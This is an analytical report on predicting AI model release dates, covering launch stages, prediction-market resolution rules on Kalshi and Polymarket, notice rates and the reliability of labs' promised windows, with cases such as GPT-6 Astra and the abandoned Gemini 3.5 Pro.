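# How announcements, previews and phased releases affect forecasts of AI model launch dates

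## The stages before a launch and what counts as a launch

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models several times a year, and many people try to predict when the next one will arrive. Some are forecasters, who assign a probability to a date and later score their predictions. Others trade on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Two of these markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, list contracts on AI model release dates that often expire within days or weeks. Success at predicting these dates depends partly on the labs' habits, such as how often they announce models in advance and how well they keep to promised dates. It also depends on what the question counts as a release, which isn't always obvious.

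On 3 September 2026 OpenAI published a full launch page for GPT-6 Astra, with benchmark scores and a price list. But according to that page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model was going that day only to "a limited set of organizations", and ChatGPT's paying subscribers and outside developers would get it "over the coming days". Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI had released it, while Semafor, in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), called it a "phased release". The software developer Simon Willison, who reviews most new models, wrote in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) that he had not tried it yet. Whether this counted as a launch mattered to people betting on the release date. The afternoon before, Polymarket traders had put the chance of a release by 3 September at 85.5%, according to Hari's *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (2026).

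From here on, a launch means the first day the general public can use a model, either free or through a plan or interface that anyone can buy. By that definition, Astra launched when ordinary subscribers got access to it, which was after 3 September.

### From internal use to general availability

The launch is one point in a longer sequence that begins with internal use, when only the lab's own people run the model. Astra was at this stage on 1 August 2026, when OpenAI reported that an internal version had produced machine-checkable results on ten open problems in mathematics. OpenAI also described Astra as its "next major model" in that post, which made the post an official notice, meaning a lab's public statement before launch day that a particular model is coming.

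An official notice doesn't have to include a date. If a lab or its chief executive gives a date or a period, such as "next month", that is a promised window. On 1 September, OpenAI posted that it planned to make Astra "available soon", which gave traders no specific date or period to hold it to. The phrase "over the coming days", used two days later, was a loose promised window.

The next stage is the restricted preview, in which only selected organisations or vetted users can use the model. Axios reported that Astra's preview was for members of the Daybreak Access programme. A restricted preview can come before a launch or replace one. Semafor compared Astra's release with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. According to Hari, Kalshi traders at the start of September gave Mythos only a 13 to 14% chance of release before 2027.

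A phased rollout is a release that reaches groups of users one after another over days or weeks. Astra was in a restricted preview and a phased rollout at the same time, because OpenAI had already announced who would get access next. This matters to forecasters because a restricted preview with no stated next step could last for months. Phases can also continue after the launch. The version of Astra that OpenAI was rolling out refused advanced cybersecurity work, such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and the company planned to loosen those limits for some users in the following weeks.

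In a public preview, anyone can already use the model, though the lab still labels it "preview", "beta" or "experimental". General availability means the lab offers the model as a stable, fully supported product. A model that has been in public preview has already launched, so general availability is usually not the launch. Under Polymarket's terms for Google's Gemini 3.2, as copied in Betapoly's *Gemini 3.2 released by*, moving an existing Preview model, such as Gemini 3.1, to general availability does not count as a new release.

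The word "preview" can mean either restricted or public access. Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1 released by* describes Astra as being in "a limited preview for trusted partners" in early September, which excluded nearly everyone. Google also uses "Preview" for Gemini models that anyone can use. A headline containing the word therefore doesn't help a forecaster until they have checked who has access.

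Models also skip stages. OpenAI planned to release Astra to selected organisations and then to paying subscribers, with no public preview in between. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6, went from a preview on 26 June 2026 to general availability on 9 July. A lab can also put a model on sale without any official notice.

### How a release-date contract works

A prediction market has to reduce this sequence to a yes-or-no question. The exchange picks a model and a date. A Yes contract pays $1 if the model is released by that date and nothing if it isn't, and a No contract does the reverse. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* uses a product launch as its example. If traders as a group think a company has a 70% chance of launching by the end of the year, Yes costs 70 cents and No costs 30.

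The price can be read as a probability because of what buyers stand to win and lose. Someone who pays 25 cents for Yes risks 25 cents to win 75 (Kalshi, *How to read probabilities*). Over many such bets, that person breaks even if the event happens a quarter of the time. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up.

A contract's price is a reliable estimate of probability only if there is enough trading. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, lists a GPT-5.6 contract on which six traders had made 12 transactions worth $35 in all. Yes shares traded at 55 cents and at 6 cents within about a day of each other, so neither price is a reliable estimate.

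Exchanges usually list several dates for the same model, and traders call the set a ladder. A release in time for the September contract is also in time for the October one, so contracts with later dates should cost more. People sometimes miss that Kalshi uses "before" a date and Polymarket uses "by" a date, so Kalshi's "before October 1" covers the same days as Polymarket's "by September 30".

A contract's outcome depends on its resolution rules, the written conditions under which it ends as Yes or No. Polymarket tells its users that the title only describes the question and that the rules determine how it resolves. Anyone on Polymarket can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750, and other users have two hours to challenge it. If they challenge twice, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote, and the whole process takes four to six days. On Kalshi, the exchange itself settles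 the contract and can review the outcome at its discretion.

### What Kalshi and Polymarket count as released

*GENRELEASE*, one of Kalshi's sets of rules, covers releases of every kind, from video games to government reports. For software, it requires public availability for download, purchase or access through official channels. Announcing a future date does not count without immediate availability. Limited betas, early access, pilot programmes, leaks, and access for developers or industry only do not count either. The software clause excludes "beta releases" without qualification, so it seems that even a beta open to everyone would not count.

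Kalshi has a shorter set of terms for AI models, *MODELRELEASE*. The lab must release the model to the public. A release to "only some paid members" counts, but a closed beta does not. The rules traders see on the Claude 5 market, reproduced in Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?*, follow these terms closely, and they too allow a release limited to a high-cost subscription tier. Hari describes the same conditions on the GPT-6 market. A trader in AI models should therefore expect the shorter terms, but should check which terms apply.

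The shorter terms do not completely rule out counting a limited release like Astra's as a launch. The organisations that got the model on 3 September were presumably paying customers of OpenAI, so someone holding Yes could have argued that they were "some paid members". The argument seems weak, because the same clause requires release to the public and those organisations had to be selected.

Kalshi has also defined a release more broadly in the past. In January 2024 it notified the US derivatives regulator of a contract on GPT-4.5. The terms in Sottile (2024), *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification*, counted a beta or test version as a release, in a clause that did not mention the public.

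Polymarket's usual wording falls between these. *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) requires the model to be accessible to the general public, which includes access through an open beta or a rolling waitlist that anyone can join. Private access, including closed betas, does not count. Polymarket's contracts on other models use the same wording. The Astra rules are less clear about unannounced launches. One sentence requires OpenAI to announce publicly that the model is open to everyone, but the next also accepts a model that anyone can use and that OpenAI has labelled on its website. The two sentences therefore conflict if OpenAI releases and labels a model without announcing it.

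The table applies the four sets of terms to five events. "Probably" marks an answer that is an interpretation because the wording does not settle the case.

| Event | Kalshi, general terms | Kalshi, AI-model terms | Polymarket, usual wording | GPT-4.5 contract in Sottile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab announces a date, but nobody outside can use the model | No | No | No | No |
| Selected organisations get access | No | Probably no | No | Probably yes |
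| Anyone can use a version labelled "beta" | No | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone can join an open rolling waitlist | Probably no | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Only subscribers to the dearest plan get access | Probably yes | Yes | Probably yes | Yes |

The beta row is the most likely to cost somebody money, because labs use such labels freely. In the waitlist case, Polymarket's wording allows a contract to resolve to Yes before a launch as defined above, while most of the people who signed up are still waiting.

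Whether a release counts also depends on who confirms it. Kalshi's AI-model terms name only the lab as the source, while its general terms rank the releasing company first and news outlets lower. Polymarket relies mainly on the company but also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. On 3 September the company and the news coverage did not quite match, since a reader of the news could have concluded that the model was out.

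### Any model, a particular model, a named model

People who ask whether OpenAI will "release something" this month may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ widely.

The easiest criterion to meet is the release of any new model. The forecasting question *Which months will Google OR OpenAI OR Anthropic release a new LLM* counts any newly named model or variant with its own identifier, so a small, cheap one like Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite counts as much as a flagship. Routine updates to an existing model don't count. The model must be generally available or in a preview that needs no individual approval. With three labs and such loose criteria, most months would probably resolve Yes. Axios noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's release alone.

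Whether a particular model ships is a narrower question, and the answer doesn't depend on what the lab calls the model. The Astra contracts on both exchanges were of this kind. They would still have paid out if OpenAI had sold the model as GPT-5.7, provided that OpenAI or credible reporting confirmed it was the model from the 1 August post.

Some forecasts also depend on whether a model ships under a particular name. Alongside its Astra contract, Kalshi ran one on "a model called GPT-6 or greater". As Hari points out, a release called "GPT-6 Astra" would pay on both, while one called just "Astra" would pay only on the Astra contract. The day before the release, the Astra contract for September traded at about 98 cents and the GPT-6 one at about 88, and nearly all of that gap reflected uncertainty about the name rather than the timing.

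Questions about a named model often count some other models too, and the rules vary. Polymarket's GPT-6 contract, in Struct's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*, also counts a model that people recognise as the successor to GPT-5 in the way that GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3. Kalshi's wording does not allow this. In the GPT-5.6 contract that Struct lists, a GPT-5.7 or GPT-5.8 would qualify but a GPT-6 would not. If OpenAI had jumped straight to GPT-6, someone betting on an early GPT-5.6 would have lost despite correctly predicting a new flagship.

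### Short windows and base rates

A short-window forecast is the probability of a launch within a stated period of days or a few weeks. It can be very low even when nearly everyone expects the model soon. At one point in August 2026, traders on Polymarket gave Astra an 89% chance of release by 31 October but a 1% chance by 15 August. Subtracting the probability for one deadline from the probability for a later one gives the chance of a release between them. The same traders gave a 40% chance of release by 15 September and 78% by 30 September, which leaves 38% for the second half of the month. OpenAI began the rollout in the first half, to which they had given 27%.

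A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters use it as their starting probability before they look at the news. If a lab had launched a model in 10 of the past 50 weeks, the base rate for any one week would be one in five.

It is hard to decide which past launches are comparable. Hari counts 16 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3, 33 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 29 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A GPT-6 by mid-September 2026 would come only about 13 months after GPT-5, so Hari put its chance in the low double digits at best. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three gaps are a very small sample, and an unlikely event may simply have happened. But the count also leaves out every flagship without a new whole number, including GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and GPT-5.6, released in July. Given the short gap between those two releases, another big model in September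 was hardly early.

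## How often labs launch models without notice

A lab's silence about its next model is weaker evidence against a launch if the lab often launches without notice. Suppose a lab launches a model in 20 weeks out of 100 and has said nothing about its next model in 72 of the other 80. If 17 of the 20 launches also came after silence, then 89 weeks were silent and 17 of those had a launch. The chance of a launch in a silent week is then about 19%, so close to the base rate of 20% that a forecaster can ignore the silence. If only 6 of the 20 launches came after silence, the chance is 6 in 78, or about 8%.

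Nobody seems to have published a count of how many launches came with official notice. The new count below covers 28 flagship launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from August 2025 to November 2026. At least four had official notice, and it is unknown whether the other 24 did. The share that came without notice could therefore be as high as 86%, but it could also be much lower.

### Which launches count

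"Flagship" has no agreed meaning. The sample includes each lab's main or most capable line: OpenAI's numbered GPT models and then Astra, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, and Google's Gemini Pro models and the larger members of the Gemini 4 family. It excludes smaller models, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Flash models in the sample is a judgement call. Sonnet 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's middle line, but economists who compile lists of major releases include it. The Flash models are built for speed and low cost, but they seem to have been Google's main new models between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4. If Gemini 3.5 Flash belongs in the sample, so do 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

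Most of the dates up to March 2026 come from two academic papers. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) lists 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, and the list in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) continues to March 2026. The first list omits Claude Opus 4.5, and the second omits Claude Opus 4.1.

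Later dates come mainly from the running log in Willison (2026), *245 posts tagged “llm-release”*, and from LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*. The tracker dates Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to 16 July 2026, a week after Willison tested it, so it may record when a model entered its catalogue rather than when the model came out. It also lists variants separately, with four entries for GPT-6 Astra, which helps explain why it shows 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days.

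The first table shows the four launches with confirmed advance notice. "Lead time" runs from the first official notice found to the launch, though any of the four may have had an earlier notice that was not found.

| Model | Launch | First official notice found | Lead time | Kind of notice | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Feb 2025 | About 6 months | Promised window, very loose | Yes, for months |
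| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 13 days | Preview, apparently restricted | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 Sept 2026 | 1 Aug 2026 | 34 days | Hint without timing, then a restricted preview | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 or 11 Nov 2026 | About two weeks earlier | About 14 days | Restricted preview | Unknown |

The tracker's date for Astra, 4 September, is the best available estimate of when organisations beyond those selected got access. GPT-5.6 appears in the tracker only from 9 July, which suggests the public could not use it during its preview.

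The second table lists the other 24. For all of them, both official notice and press leaks are unknown.

| Lab | Launches with notice unknown |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (5) | GPT-5.1 (12 Nov 2025), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec 2025), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar 2026), GPT-5.5 (24 Apr 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov 2026) |
| Anthropic (11) | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug 2025), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sept 2025), Opus 4.5 (late Nov 2025), Opus 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr 2026), Opus 4.8 (probably May or June 2026), Fable 5 (probably May or June 2026), Opus 5 (24 July 2026), Fable 5.1 (1 Sept 2026), Opus 5.5 (22 Sept 2026), Fable 5.2 (9 or 10 Nov 2026) |
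| Google (8) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025), 3.1 Pro (19 Feb 2026), 3.5 Flash (date unknown, before 21 July 2026), 3.6 Flash (21 July 2026), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug 2026), 3.8 Flash (2 Sept 2026), 4 Argon (13 Oct 2026), 4 Neon (18 Nov 2026) |

### What share had notice

At least three of OpenAI's eight launches and at least one of Google's nine had official notice. No notice was found for any of Anthropic's eleven. The total is therefore at least 4 of 28 launches, or 14%. The 95% interval around that minimum, using Wilson's method for small samples, is 6% to 31%. Excluding the four Flash models would raise the minimum to 17%.

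An interval for the share of launches without notice has to allow for the unknown cases as well as the small sample. The share is 86% (interval 69% to 94%) if none of the 24 unknown launches had notice, and zero (interval 0 to 12%) if all of them did. Together these give a range of 0 to 94%, which is too wide to be useful in a forecast. Even this range is valid only if the launches are independent, and they probably aren't, because a lab's publicity habits are likely to carry over from one model to the next.

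Most of the 28 launches had notice only if at least 11 of the 24 unknown cases did. That could easily be true if every passing remark by an executive counts as notice. It seems less likely if notice has to include some indication of timing, since companies that release models this often have little reason to announce each one in advance. But that is a guess about the labs' motives, and no launch in the sample has a record complete enough to show that it came without notice.

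Willison's log can't reliably fill the gaps, because a launch-day post may leave out earlier notice. Willison covers most new models within a day or so and sometimes mentions that a lab had promised one. But the entry on GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention any earlier notice, although OpenAI had been writing about that model for a month. The entries on Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra don't mention any either, but this is poor evidence that those models launched without notice.

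Astra is the only one of these four cases in which the first notice was a hint without timing. If hints don't count as notice, the total is still four, because Astra also had a restricted preview and a loose promised window, but its lead time drops from 34 days to one.

A stricter test would require the lab to have given a time frame for the public launch. GPT-5 and Astra pass, but no such statement is on record for GPT-5.6 or Gemini 4 Carbon. The minimum share of launches with notice therefore falls to 2 in 28, or 7%, with an interval from 2% to 23%. The treatment of hints could matter far more among the 24 unknown cases, because a vague remark in an interview is the hardest kind of notice to find a year later.

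### How each lab gives notice

Of the three labs, OpenAI has the most established practice of giving notice, and Astra is its best-documented case. Six days after the hint of 1 August, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which described Astra as "one of our upcoming models". The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its safety rules' level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said it published this to be open with the public and with safety and security researchers.

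The 7 August post suggested to forecasters that a launch might come sooner, because it confirmed that the model existed and that OpenAI was testing it. But it also gave them a reason to expect a later launch, because a model at the critical level needs stronger safeguards before release. Axios reported that OpenAI did slow Astra down to add safety testing.

The last notice before release was just as mixed. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra had reached the critical level. The resulting Reuters story, published in India the next morning as Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* (2026), reported that the model needed additional safety measures before launch. OpenAI had already been working on those safeguards for weeks, but a reader could easily have taken the story for news of a delay. On 3 September,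 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT‑6 Astra that day.

GPT-5 had a longer and vaguer build-up. According to *Forget GPT-5*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a roadmap on X in February 2025 and said in the comments that GPT-5 was "weeks/months" away. In April he said that two other models would come first and that GPT-5 would be delayed by a couple of months. It launched on 7 August. The article is not a strong source, since it dates GPT-4o two months too early, but the academic calendars also put GPT-5's launch in August. By the strict definition GPT-5 had about six months' notice, though for most of that time the notice didn't help forecasters predict the launch week.

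No public notice has come to light for some OpenAI launches either. On 22 September 2026, the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about an hour after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The timing may have been a coincidence, or OpenAI may have had the models ready and waited for a rival to release first. A lab that times a launch this way would have good reason not to announce a date. On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which at least one outside developer, Theo Browne, had already tried. Willison quotes from a feedback letter that Browne sent to OpenAI before the release. Such private access isn't official notice, but it means that some people outside the lab may expect a launch that surprises the public.

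Anthropic gave its clearest notice for Haiku 5.5, a small model outside the sample. It released its 5.5 generation one size at a time, starting with the largest of the three, Opus 5.5, on 22 September 2026. When it released the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, it said Haiku 5.5 would be available "in the coming weeks". Willison used the word "reiterates" for this statement, so Anthropic must have made it at least once before. The tracker dates Haiku 5.5's release to 7 October, nine days after Sonnet 5.5.

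That launch fits a pattern in which Anthropic releases its strongest model first and then promises the cheaper versions. If this is a habit, Anthropic's announcements will be more useful for forecasting a Haiku launch than an Opus or Fable launch, but the evidence comes from a single generation of models. For Opus 4.6, Borri and colleagues record general availability on the day of release, which makes a separate period of restricted access unlikely but doesn't exclude an earlier hint. Willison had been offline kayaking for much of the day Anthropic launched Opus 5 and had not yet tried the model. This suggests that at least one close observer didn't expect the launch that day, although he might have gone kayaking even if he had expected it.

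Google's best-recorded case is Gemini 4 Carbon. In late October 2026, Google announced it for "a subset of cyber defenders" (selected people who protect computer systems from attack). About two weeks later, it opened Carbon to anyone else willing to pay, through its developer interface and its most expensive subscription. Gemini 4 Argon went on sale to developers and $100-a-month subscribers on 13 October, and Gemini 4 Neon was released on 18 November. Willison mentions no restricted stage in the entries on Argon and Neon.

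Astra and Carbon both reached the security world before the public, and fear of cyberattacks also led to most of the earlier notice of Astra. According to Semafor, access was initially limited to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities first. Models may therefore be more likely to get notice when their hacking skills worry their makers. If so, notice should become more common as models get better at hacking, and the share of 2025 launches that had notice would be too low an estimate for late 2026. But two cases are not enough to establish a trend, and the later Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had no known notice.

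### Do the academic calendars show surprise?

Economists have built calendars of AI model releases to find out whether financial markets react to new models. They use event studies, which compare prices shortly before and after a set of dates. Such a study works best when the event brings news, but these economists rely on a much weaker assumption than that launches come as a surprise.

In one of their main tests, Andrews and Farboodi assume that releases fall at random within each calendar year. They draw 5,000 sets of fake release dates and check whether US bond yields moved more around the real dates than around the fake ones. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, assumes that release dates are unrelated to anything else that would move yields. Both assumptions could hold even if labs announced every launch a month ahead, because a date can be unrelated to the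 bond market and still be public knowledge.

Andrews and Farboodi also allow for information getting out early by starting their preferred measurement 30 trading days before each release. They give examples of outsiders who had models in advance. METR, which evaluates AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Björkegren starts 15 trading days before release and cites GPT-5 as an example of leakage. A prediction market on the week of that launch began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days ahead, and information about how much better the model would be had been emerging gradually for months.

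Bond investors seem to have partly anticipated releases of closed models, which the public cannot download. Björkegren estimates that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had fallen by 0.125 percentage points by the day before release and by 0.172 points by five days after it, so nearly three-quarters of the fall came before launch day.

Share prices follow a similar pattern. Borri and colleagues compared companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use grows quickly with companies at the opposite end of the scale. Over the three trading days centred on a major release, the first group outperformed the second by 1.13%. The difference was 0.70% over the release day and the day after, so more than a third of the three-day effect came on the day before the launch.

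These figures are suggestive at best, and they don't help to classify the 24 unknown launches. Borri and colleagues studied only 29 major releases, and the estimate for the last two days is of borderline statistical significance. It also seems unlikely that many bond traders follow rumours about AI models, so the early fall in yields may have some other cause. Even if information about the models did move prices, it could have concerned their quality rather than their release dates.

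The calendars are more useful for checking dates, partly because they disagree. Andrews and Farboodi date Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 January 2025, while the other two calendars put Gemini 2.0 at 11 December 2024, presumably because they record different stages of the same release. Using the later date would make the lead time calculated for that model 50 days longer. The dates are little help in predicting the day of the week of a release. Only two of Andrews and Farboodi's 30 releases fell on a Friday, but the differences between days were not statistically significant, and 30 releases are too few to detect anything but a strong preference.

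### Notices that no launch followed

The count's main limitation is that it measures only how many launches had notice, while someone who has just read an announcement needs to know how many announcements lead to a launch, and how soon. Filling in every unknown cell would not fix this.

The share of launches that came with notice can be very different from the share of announcements that led to a launch. Suppose that labs launch 20 models in a year and announced five of them beforehand, so 25% of launches came with notice. If the labs had announced ten models in total, half of the announcements led to a launch. If they had announced only those five, all of them did. A table of launches would look identical in both cases, because a model that a lab announces but never ships has no launch date and so no row.

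On 2 September 2026, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash to the public and a version called 3.8 Flash Cyber to "trusted defenders" only. About eight weeks later, it announced Gemini 4 Carbon in similar terms. Carbon reached the public in two weeks and is in the first table as a launch with notice. Flash Cyber does not appear in the *AI Model Release Tracker* up to early November and is in neither table. Someone who looked only at the tables would conclude that Google releases models to the public two weeks after giving them to security specialists.

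A careful reader could have noticed that the name "Flash Cyber" suggests a product Google meant for specialists from the start, whereas Carbon was part of the main Gemini 4 family. But Anthropic's Mythos, still under restricted release in early September, was not obviously a niche product. A table of launches would also miss Gemini 3.5 Pro, because it does not appear in the tracker's lists for July to October.

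Labs disclosed six models before any launch, and four of them (67%) launched, all but Mythos and Flash Cyber. A short-window forecast also needs a time limit. Only GPT-5.6 and Carbon (33%) launched within 30 days of the first notice found. Astra missed that limit by four days, but counting from the 7 August post instead of the 1 August hint would include it and raise the share to 50%.

These percentages are not reliable enough to trade on. Four of the six models were included because they launched, and the other two because they are well-known exceptions. A usable figure would require recording notices as labs issue them and following each one for the same fixed period, whatever happens to the model. With a 30-day period, Altman's "weeks/months" of February 2025 would count as a notice without a launch, even though GPT-5 eventually came out.

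## How reliable promised launch dates are

On 19 May 2026 Google said it would release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month, but it never released the model. A table of launches leaves out such models, so a fair test of promised dates has to start with the promises and check the outcome of each.

The sample is eight models with a promised launch window on record, from o3 in December 2024 to Claude Haiku 5.5 in September 2026. One of the eight windows was too vague to miss. Of the other seven models, labs launched four on time (57%) and two late, and Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro. The median slip was therefore zero days. The 95% interval for the on-time rate runs from 25% to 84%, so labs could be meeting their dates most of the time or only a quarter of the time.

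### What happened to Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro at I/O, its annual developer conference, on the day it released the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, said that the company was already using Pro internally and "we look forward to rolling it out next month". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had been firmer at an earlier press briefing. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026) reports that he said Google was still testing and refining the model, but "it will roll out to everyone next month". Because he said "to everyone", a restricted preview in June would not have kept that promise.

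Google seems to have released only a restricted preview in June. The consumer guide *Gemini 3.5 Pro* reports that by the middle of the month a few business customers could test the model, and prediction markets put the chance of release by 30 June at 50 to 55%. According to a mid-July Bloomberg report, Google changed Gemini's training data in late June, hoping to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. Li, in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, infers from this that development had been reset since the conference. This seems right, and it suggests that Google was already going to miss the June date before the month ended, since a lab that is still changing a model's training data days before the deadline is unlikely to be about to release it.

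Ten current and former employees described frustration inside Google, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. Bloomberg also reported that Google had to coordinate several AI teams, unlike its smaller rivals. It described the model as months behind schedule, although the public deadline had passed only about two weeks earlier. Google may have had an earlier internal schedule, in which case the model was already late when Pichai promised it for June. Or the reporters may have included further delay that they expected.

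Google's replies became vaguer as the summer went on. In mid-July a spokesperson said that the company was testing 3.5 Pro and "an upgraded Flash model" with partners. The spokesperson also mentioned talks with the US government about model testing, but according to the reporting, the delay was due to coding and not to any review. On 21 July Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and a cheaper model, Flash-Lite. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* said that 3.5 Pro would be broadly available "as soon as it's ready" and that the company looked forward to releasing it "soon". It also said that Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

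| Date in 2026 | Google's position on 3.5 Pro | Days since the window closed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Release "next month" | Window still open |
| Mid-July | In testing with partners, no date | About 16 |
| 21 July | "As soon as it's ready" | 21 |
| 3 September | "Coming soon" on Google's website | 65 |
| 30 September | No longer plans to release it | 92 |

The research firm SemiAnalysis guessed the outcome seven weeks before Google confirmed it. On 11 August it said Google had possibly shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). There was already good reason for this guess, because Google had replaced its launch date with a condition and was training the next generation while the current one was still unfinished.

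In the meantime Google kept shipping Flash models, and had released four by 2 September, as Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. The Flash and Pro lines were moving separately, so a forecaster who looked only at how often Google released a Gemini model would have wrongly concluded that 3.5 Pro must be close because the company was speeding up. Shao cites a *Wall Street Journal* account that Flash models take less computing power to modify than Pro models, so several research teams can try out different changes in parallel. Google was also short of computing power while customers were buying more and more access to its models, which gave it a commercial reason to put effort into Flash.

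The same newspaper reported that Google had discarded several internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash already beat the previous Pro model on some difficult coding and agent tests when it came out in May. Each new Flash raised the standard that the more expensive Pro had to meet, so Pro became harder to justify as the delay went on.

On 30 September, a Google spokesperson told Reuters that the company no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, in a story carried by The Express Tribune as *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). The same day, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave it to selected cybersecurity partners, but offered no timeline for a public release. Argon went on sale 13 days later. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Reuters describing it as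 an attempt to regain ground after months of delays.

Argon is probably not 3.5 Pro under a new name. Google was testing 3.5 Pro with partners when it had only begun pre-training Gemini 4, and the spokesperson described Argon as larger than the earlier Pro models. Counting Argon as the promised model would give a delay of 105 days.

The previous section counted Argon among the launches where it was unknown whether there had been official notice. With Argon's announcement included, at least 5 of the 28 flagship launches had notice, or 18%, with an interval from 8% to 36%. The count is arguably six, because Google mentioned "an upgraded Flash model" a few days before it released 3.6 Flash.

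In July, August and September, anyone who bet each week that Google would launch the model that week lost 13 times in a row. The bet was tempting because the model was overdue and Google was still saying it would come.

### Eight promises and their outcomes

Most promised windows have no exact end, so measuring a slip requires choosing one. In the table, "coming days" means within a week, any phrase about weeks means within four weeks, and "early" in a year means by the end of March. These readings are judgement calls, and two of them affect the result.

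| Model | Date of promise | Wording | Launch | Days from promise to launch | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Dec 2024 or soon after | Early 2025 (as reported) | 16 Apr 2025 | About 117 | 16 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 Feb 2025 | "weeks" | 27 Feb 2025 | 15 | None |
| GPT-5 | 12 Feb 2025 | "months" | 7 Aug 2025 | 176 | Cannot be measured |
| o4-mini | 4 Apr 2025 | "probably in a couple of weeks" | 16 Apr 2025 | 12 | None |
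| o3-pro | 16 Apr 2025 | "in a few weeks" | 10 June 2025 | 55 | 27 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro | 19 May 2026 | "next month" | Never | None | Never launched |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept 2026 | "over the coming days" | 4 Sept 2026 | 1 | None |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 Sept 2026 | "in the coming weeks" | 7 Oct 2026 | 9 | None |

OpenAI made six of the eight promises, so this is mostly a record of one company. The five oldest promises also date from when OpenAI was selling two families of models, the GPT series and the "o-series" of reasoning models, and was unsure how to combine them. Its plans may be steadier now.

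o3 had the strangest path to launch. OpenAI previewed it on 20 December 2024, according to TechTarget, and planned to launch it early in 2025, according to Mindplex's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will launch GPT 4.5 and GPT-5 soon* (2025). Then on 12 February Altman cancelled it. The roadmap that Altman posted that day, which Willison (2025) quotes, said that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 and "no longer ship o3 as a standalone model". Fifty-one days later Altman announced a "change of plans", in another post that Willison (2025) quotes. OpenAI would release o3 after all, along with the smaller o4-mini, "probably in a couple of weeks". Both came out 12 days after that.

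OpenAI cancelled o3 in February 2025 but later released it, so anyone who had treated the cancellation as final would have lost money betting on it. A lab's statement that it will not release a model describes its current plans, much as a promised date does. Google's abandonment of 3.5 Pro looks more likely to last, because Google had a newer and larger model to sell in its place, whereas OpenAI had no finished replacement for o3 when it announced the cancellation.

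The February roadmap also contained the promises for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The previous section applied Altman's "weeks / months" to GPT-5 alone, but he was answering a question about both models and meant weeks for GPT-4.5 and months for GPT-5. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5 in a matter of months* (2025) reported it that way the same day. GPT-4.5 arrived 15 days later as a "research preview" for developers and Pro subscribers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). This counts as a launch because anyone could buy the Pro plan.

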